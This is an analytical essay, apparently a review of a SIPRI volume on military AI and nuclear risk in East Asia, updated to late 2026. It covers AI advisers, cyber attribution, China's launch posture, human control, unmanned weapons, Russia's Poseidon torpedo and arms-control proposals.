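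Jiang Tianjiao is sceptical about AI's strategic role partly because history, culture, religion and rivalry between government departments all influence leaders' decisions. These influences would make an opponent's behaviour hard for software to predict, but a frightened leader could still rely on its advice if it seemed impartial.

Commanders may need an AI adviser most at sea. Arie mentions press reports that China was developing one to help nuclear submarine commanders understand their surroundings and make decisions. A submerged submarine has difficulty communicating with headquarters, so its commander has fewer people to consult and fewer ways to check the AI's advice. Arie worries that AI introduced for such tactical purposes could lead to nuclear use that nobody had thought through strategically.

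### Cyberattack and the problem of blame

An enemy can attack both warning systems and AI advisers. Liu Yangyue examines whether machine learning makes it easier to deter cyberattacks, either by making them unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial) or by threatening retaliation (deterrence by punishment). He thinks deterrence can work only against some attackers, chiefly states planning attacks with severe consequences.

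Machine learning can help the defender recognise attacks that resemble past ones, monitor a network with fewer people and respond sooner. It may also find clues to the attacker's identity, such as fragments of code that resemble known malicious software. A threat to retaliate is more credible if the attacker cannot stay anonymous.

Attackers can learn to deceive defensive software that uses machine learning, or "poison" it by corrupting the data from which it learns, so defenders must protect that software too. Machine learning also helps attackers find weaknesses and automate work such as writing deceptive messages to particular people, which lets them approach more targets at once.

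Liu's most important argument is that AI could make it harder to tell who is behind a cyberattack. Investigators can often narrow down the suspects because few organisations can carry out a sophisticated attack. His example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities and required intelligence and skills that pointed to a state. If AI enabled small groups to do similar work, sophistication would no longer be good evidence that a state was responsible. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear command system could then blame a rival for a criminal gang's work.

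AI has become much better at finding software vulnerabilities since 2019, which strengthens this argument. But such an attack requires more than skill. Stuxnet's target had no direct internet connection, so the attackers needed another way in. They also needed detailed knowledge of the equipment. States still have a large advantage in both access and knowledge, and investigators can still draw conclusions from them.

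Liu also expects defenders to need more data than one country can collect. This would encourage allies to share intelligence, but it could divide cyberspace further into hostile blocs and make common rules harder to agree on. He leaves open whether machine learning will strengthen deterrence overall.

Su Fei suggests that AI could help North Korea find previously unknown flaws in South Korean and American computer systems. If North Korea compromised nuclear command and control, the US promise to defend South Korea might lose its effect. Investigators blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and for WannaCry, which affected more than 150 countries in 2017. These attacks showed that it was willing to cause disruption, but they are weaker evidence that it could compromise a nuclear command network, because neither involved anything like one.

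Su notes that Americans had discussed "left of launch" cyberattacks, which would disable North Korean missiles before they could take off. A government that fears such an attack could mistake a computer fault in a crisis for the start of one. It might then give field commanders authority to fire, or fire while its orders could still get through. Cai Cuihong adds that a state may not know that someone has entered its nuclear systems. An intruder could therefore hide a real attack (a false negative) or fake one (a false positive).

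### China's move towards faster response

Some Chinese experts already saw a need to act faster in 2018. One told the Beijing workshop that automation of nuclear response was a "fact, rather than a guess", since Russia and the United States were no longer merely considering launch on warning. Another said that China still had a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but that it would have to take countermeasures in advance if successive American attacks threatened to turn its second strike into a "third strike", with no chance to retaliate.

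China has since improved its ability to detect incoming attacks. Su and colleagues describe a growing network of satellites and long-range radars, including some for detecting stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles, which Chinese analysts had feared their sensors would miss. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could respond "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed.

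The US government has claimed that China may be moving to launch on warning, citing China's new missile silos as part of the evidence. The silos alone are not conclusive, because they have other uses. Yang's statement is more direct evidence, but he was not announcing policy. Together with the new sensors, the silos and Yang's statement make Saalman's expectation of a faster Chinese response look sound. Her expectation about automation has less support because, according to Su and colleagues, nobody had directly linked AI to these efforts as of October 2025.

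### What governments mean by human control

In public, governments have moved towards Li's position. France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States endorsed a plan from an international summit that September calling for "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues find broad agreement among Russian experts on a human-centred approach, and a similar but unofficial discussion in India.

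Governments that agree on the principle have not agreed on rules. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia were among those that voted against it. Su and colleagues warn that governments may change their positions if they come to see an advantage in responding at machine speed.

The US–China statement is important because it came from the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It still allows both governments to use AI to judge whether an attack is under way, rank the possible responses and recommend one. Most of the dangers Saalman and Arie describe arise at those earlier stages.

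Governments also disagree about what counts as control. With a human "in the loop", a system normally waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human "on the loop", it can act unless a person intervenes. Su and colleagues found that states had not clearly defined which actions must remain under human oversight. A strict approval rule does not prevent automation bias, because a leader can comply with it while accepting every recommendation. Petrov could question the alarm because he knew the satellite system might be wrong and could check it against separate radar reports. A rule meant to preserve that kind of judgement would have to cover the information and time available to the people in charge, as well as their right to refuse.

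## Unmanned weapons, escalation and arms control

A conventional clash could push leaders towards using nuclear weapons, even if they keep control of that decision. In Saalman's volume, Cai Cuihong describes three ways military AI could turn a small conflict into a large one.

The first is that AI blurs the boundary between conventional and nuclear war. Better tracking and guidance could let conventional weapons destroy nuclear ones, even missiles in hardened silos. Governments also threaten conventional attacks more readily than nuclear ones. The threatened country might give in, but it might instead use its nuclear weapons before losing them, in response to an attack that destroyed only some of them, or by accident in the confusion.

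AI also gives governments more options for using force. An autonomous weapon puts none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, so leaders face less opposition at home and may fight where they would otherwise have negotiated. Finally, Cai writes that a country may misread another's intent and take an unmanned patrol, or the crash of a hacked drone, for a serious provocation.

Governments have so far handled the loss of unmanned vehicles fairly calmly. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it within days. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Because losing a drone causes no casualties, governments are more willing to send one and can more easily tolerate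 its loss. But neither incident endangered anyone's nuclear weapons, and a government that feared for its retaliatory force would find restraint much harder.

### Swarms around American ships

Saalman describes a case that could combine all three routes. In 2018 the US government proposed low-yield nuclear warheads for submarine-launched ballistic missiles and a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. She argues that China could respond by using swarms, large groups of cheap unmanned vehicles that coordinate their movements, to follow and perhaps intercept dual-capable American vessels. Like decoys, swarms could overwhelm a more advanced opponent by their numbers. Off Taiwan, or in the East or South China Sea, an American captain might be unable to tell whether a swarm was watching the ship or about to attack it, and China might not know whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Saalman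 (2020) later singled out collisions between unmanned vehicles, accidental or deliberate, as a way a crisis could escalate.

The United States had deployed the low-yield warhead on some of its Trident missiles by early 2020. This did little to create the ambiguity Saalman describes, because the submarines that carry Trident were already nuclear-armed. The cruise missile, which the US Navy plans to field in the 2030s, matters more because it could put nuclear weapons on attack submarines that now carry only conventional missiles.

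Following those submarines with a swarm would be difficult. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so the vehicles would have to exchange slow acoustic messages, and small battery-powered craft could not keep up with a fast nuclear submarine for long. Saalman herself lists underwater swarms among "challenging or hypothetical domains". Shadowing surface ships is more plausible. Li Xiang points out that poor communications under water would also make an unmanned vehicle hard to control or recall. It might continue a chase after its government had decided to back down.

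### Fewer casualties, more wars?

Jiang Tianjiao uses history to support the argument that unmanned weapons make it easier to resort to force. He thinks major powers have avoided war with each other partly because people learned from two world wars how destructive it is, and partly because of nuclear weapons. Unmanned forces would weaken the first restraint by sparing the attacker's soldiers, and AI surveillance would weaken the second by making nuclear forces easier to find. Jiang also expects companies to profit from AI-enabled war, which would give them a financial interest in it.

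This applies only to the losses an attacker expects at the outset. The other side can still strike bases, ships and cities. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones in enormous numbers and still lost a great many soldiers. Unmanned weapons are therefore more likely to encourage patrols and single strikes than a deliberate decision to start a major war. Those smaller actions are still worrying, because the routes to escalation that Cai describes begin with incidents of this kind.

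Jiang suspects that people exaggerate AI's strategic role. He also distinguishes between defeating an opponent and deterring one. AI can make fighting more efficient, but deterrence depends on how an opponent's leaders judge their situation. Jiang cites the political scientists Robert Jervis and Richard Ned Lebow, who criticised deterrence theory for assuming that leaders are rational. AI may do little to influence leaders who are not rational.

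The distinction is sound for most conventional conflicts but weaker for nuclear ones, where deterrence depends on whether the retaliatory force would survive. A tool that helped destroy that force would also affect deterrence, as Jiang's own warning about surveillance implies.

### The case against Poseidon

Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, nuclear engineers at Seoul National University, want to ban unmanned vehicles that both carry nuclear weapons and run on a nuclear reactor. Their main example is Poseidon, a Russian torpedo about 24 metres long, with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and a speed of 185 kilometres an hour. Its warhead and reactor stay in the same hull until the attack, so the explosion would also scatter the reactor's contents.

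To estimate the damage, Hwang and Kim compare a 300-kiloton warhead with a reactor that generates 10 megawatts of electricity for a year. They calculate that each releases about 1,300 terajoules of energy. This is about right if one counts the reactor's heat. Ten megawatts for a year is about 315 terajoules of electricity, and a small reactor that converted a quarter of its heat into electricity would produce about 1,260 terajoules of heat to generate that much.

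If the reactor and a warhead release the same energy by splitting atoms, they produce similar quantities of fission products, the radioactive fragments of those atoms. Hwang and Kim argue that the reactor also makes plutonium and other heavy elements that decay very slowly, while a warhead makes few of them. They conclude that contamination from the reactor would last more than 100,000 years, about 1,000 times longer than contamination from a warhead.

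That conclusion is wrong. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years whether it comes from a reactor or a bomb, and bombs leave a good deal of it because some of their plutonium does not split and neutrons turn some of their uranium into plutonium. Atmospheric nuclear tests released about 190 megatons of fission energy and spread more than three tonnes of plutonium around the world, or roughly 5 kilograms for every 300 kilotons. A 10-megawatt reactor using ordinary low-enriched fuel would make a comparable amount, a few kilograms, in a year.

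A year is also far too long for the comparison. At 185 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would cover its full range in 54 hours, less than 1 per cent of a year. Its reactor would contain correspondingly little fission product or plutonium, unless it had already run for months on patrol or in tests. Hwang and Kim report a warhead of up to 2 megatons, nearly seven times the size of the one in their comparison. In an attack, the warhead would probably cause most of the lasting contamination.

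Hwang and Kim's argument is stronger for peacetime. A reactor at sea with no crew to repair it would suffer vibration, corrosion and wear, and it could leak. They want governments to apply the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires them to report accidents that could spread radioactive material across borders. Russia could apply it without giving up the weapon.

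A ban would be much harder to achieve. Hwang and Kim want a resolution under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and say that Poseidon violates Article VI. But that article obliges countries to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and does not prohibit any particular weapon. Russia also has a strategic argument for Poseidon, which Vasily Kashin, a Russian specialist on China's defence industry, describes in Saalman's volume as a way to strengthen Russia's retaliatory force. A weapon that takes two days to cross an ocean is poorly suited to a surprise attack, though Russia could shorten the journey by positioning it in advance.

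Russia has continued the programme. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin said that a submarine had launched Poseidon and that the weapon's reactor had run for the first time in such a test (Nilsen, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, 2026). The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry Poseidon, went to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs. Russia had originally planned to have it in service by 2020. ifeng's *Nuclear Warhead plus Nuclear Power* (2026), citing the newspaper *Izvestia*, reports that Russian experts expect the first Poseidons to be on duty before 2030. Poseidon concerns East Asia more directly than it did in 2019 because the *Khabarovsk* will join the Pacific Fleet, where Nilsen says Russia is building a facility for the weapon.

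### What makes a weapon controllable

Nishida Michiru sets out four conditions that arms control generally has to meet:

1. It brings a significant benefit to strategic stability.
2. It defines the controlled object clearly enough to distinguish it from everything else.
3. Each side can verify that the other is complying.
4. The object has little dual use, meaning few civilian or non-nuclear purposes.

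Missiles and their launchers met these conditions fairly well, which is why nuclear treaties began with them. Machine learning meets them much less well. Its methods have both civilian and military uses and spread quickly, so an agreement among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would leave out many countries.

Nishida's ranking of military AI from offence to defence has six steps, and he suggests measures for each.

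| Use of AI, from offence to defence | Effect on stability | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear forces themselves | Risk of accidental or unauthorised use | A ban, or a promise of meaningful human control |
| 2. Conventional autonomous weapons that attack nuclear forces or their command | Fear of a disarming strike or the loss of command | Keep-out distances; a ban on attacking command systems |
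| 3. Surveillance of an opponent's nuclear forces | Reassuring alone, threatening alongside accurate weapons | Limits on the number of those weapons |
| 4. Missile defence | Less confidence in the opponent's retaliatory force | Visits to each other's sites |
| 5. Early warning | Fewer launches by mistake | Encouragement; shared algorithms |
| 6. A trusted adviser to leaders | Fewer launches by mistake, unless someone hacks it | Moderate use; a promise not to attack or hack it |

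Nishida orders systems by their purpose and wants governments to shift their effort towards the defensive end. An opponent may see a system's purpose differently, however. Nishida acknowledges this problem for missile defence and expects no real solution soon. Early warning has a similar problem, because a faster system can also make launch on warning more attractive.

### Why Nishida prefers limits on behaviour

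If two countries agreed that their armed underwater vehicles may not choose their own targets, inspections would not be enough to verify compliance. Inspectors could board a ship and find that a vehicle's program waits for a human order, but a technician could install a different program after they leave.

The agreement meets Nishida's first condition, since it could prevent an unintended attack. The second is harder to meet because the permitted and forbidden vehicles look the same. The agreement fails the third once inspectors leave, because the software could then be changed unseen, whereas replacing a missile silo takes months of construction that satellites can see. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the program, but this would only prove what the vehicle was running that day. Permanent monitoring might reveal a later change, but it would give a rival access to the computer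 inside a weapon. The fourth condition is also a problem, because much of the software that helps a vehicle recognise a ship and steer towards it has civilian uses too.

A rule about where the vehicle may go is easier to check, because a country that detects the vehicle in a forbidden area has found a violation, whatever program it is running. Nishida therefore thinks limits on behaviour could apply to almost every step of the spectrum, while limits on weapons suit only a few.

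Nishida does not think such limits would be easy. Countries already notify one another of missile tests, but an opponent's autonomous system might not handle a notification correctly. A hotline is little use if leaders have no time to talk. The software problem also affects visits, though Nishida thinks it matters less there because visits are meant to build familiarity rather than prove compliance. Repeated visits could slowly build trust, but the technology may change too quickly for that.

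### Keep-out distances and shared algorithms

Nishida takes the idea of a keep-out distance from Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation. Countries would promise not to station autonomous weapons capable of a disarming strike within a certain distance of each other's mobile missile launchers. The distance would give countries time to react to slow weapons. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs two and a half hours to cover 500 kilometres, but a missile at five times the speed of sound needs about five minutes.

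The rule must also keep the launchers' locations secret. Circles around individual launchers would reveal them, so the countries would have to draw large zones around whole regions. This might work for China, whose missiles can operate far inland, but it would hardly work in Korea, where a zone extending 500 kilometres from North Korea's launchers would cover nearly every base in the South.

Geist and Lohn also suggest "radical transparency", under which a country would show its opponents the algorithm that helps it judge whether a conflict is escalating. Opponents could then learn which actions might alarm the country and avoid them. But an attacker could also run the program thousands of times to find an attack it would miss, which is the kind of false negative that Chinese analysts are said to fear. The software problem also applies here, since nobody could be sure that the country used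 the algorithm it had shared.

Sharing information about launches is safer, but even that has proved difficult. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to exchange data from their warning systems, but it never opened.

### Vulnerability and confidence

Li Xiang wants China and the United States to exchange information about their plans for AI in strategic weapons and to recognise that each is vulnerable to the other's retaliation. The aim is to assure China that the United States will not use better reconnaissance to strike first in a crisis.

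Such a statement would not require inspectors, but it would not remove any satellites or missiles. Its value would be that if Washington accepted that it could not escape Chinese retaliation, it would have less reason to build missile defences. American governments have avoided acknowledging this vulnerability to China, partly because Japan and South Korea might wonder whether the United States would still risk nuclear war for them. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's plan for a national missile shield, runs counter to accepting that vulnerability.

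Saalman's concluding chapter lists further confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications, visits and hotlines that make it harder to misread an opponent but do not necessarily limit weapons. Technical experts at the Beijing workshop suggested designing a military AI system so that no part could exceed its level of authority. This is more precise than a general promise of human control, but a rival could not easily check that the rule had been followed. One American participant complained that crisis exercises present events one at a time, whereas events in a real crisis overlap.

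Participants disagreed about where to hold talks. Some proposed UN bodies. Chinese experts, noting the UN's crowded agenda, also suggested the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, but Americans doubted that such bodies could overcome bloc politics. Vadim Kozyulin wanted to add armed drones to European agreements under which governments exchange data on weapons and notify one another of exercises, and perhaps to create similar agreements in East Asia. Russia's withdrawal in 2023 has since greatly weakened one of these agreements, the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

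Saalman (2020) thought it might be too early for a formal agreement and recommended starting with unofficial and semi-official talks to prepare for three-way talks among China, Russia and the United States. The SIPRI project's final report was more ambitious. It proposed that nuclear-armed states work together on AI safety, explore how AI could help arms control and agree on concrete limits to AI in their nuclear forces, according to SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*.

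### The proposals in late 2026

Governments have made the most progress on the broadest proposal, human control over nuclear use, and much less on limiting weapons or opening them to inspection. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* found no framework devoted to the subject. It warned that technical limits could soon be out of date, and that existing non-proliferation monitoring, which looks for physical activity and tangible evidence, is poorly suited to AI. Nishida's second and third conditions are still the main obstacles.

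China has become more willing to discuss these technologies. On 27 November 2025 it published a white paper on arms control that, for the first time, included a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a May 2026 policy brief, takes this as a sign that China will be more active. Jiang also reports that Beijing blames the danger on the unilateralism of certain countries rather than on the technology. This view gives a government less reason to offer limits on its own weapons.

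Jiang sounds more worried than in 2019, and now describes an AI-triggered nuclear crisis as a potentially catastrophic risk. The brief revives several ideas from the SIPRI volume. It proposes that China and the United States promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems, as Nishida had suggested for AI advisers. The two countries would also set up new hotlines, agree on how to handle accidents involving unmanned equipment, and resume their talks on strategic stability.

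The brief's most concrete proposal is to ban unmanned platforms from carrying nuclear weapons. China and the United States would first keep such platforms out of disputed areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would then consult other countries about a worldwide ban and eventually a treaty. The proposal meets Nishida's conditions better than a ban on autonomous software would, because a nuclear warhead is a physical object with no civilian use. However, it needs a clearer definition of an unmanned platform, since a nuclear cruise missile is also an unmanned vehicle. Verification would also be difficult, because checking a submerged vehicle for a warhead would require close access. The first step would not cover Russia's Poseidon, since it would apply only to China and the United States.

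Limits on older nuclear weapons lapsed in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty restricting US and Russian strategic forces, expired. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Kommersant*'s *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026). DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September. Renewing the old limits would not have restrained Poseidon, because they applied only to ballistic missiles and bombers.

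In November China was resisting a nuclear arms treaty with the United States and Russia, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026), which pointed to China's smaller arsenal. Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen that month. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, Blinova (2026) wrote in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Saalman had hoped in 2020 for talks among these three countries, but the principles their leaders endorsed do not limit any weapon.
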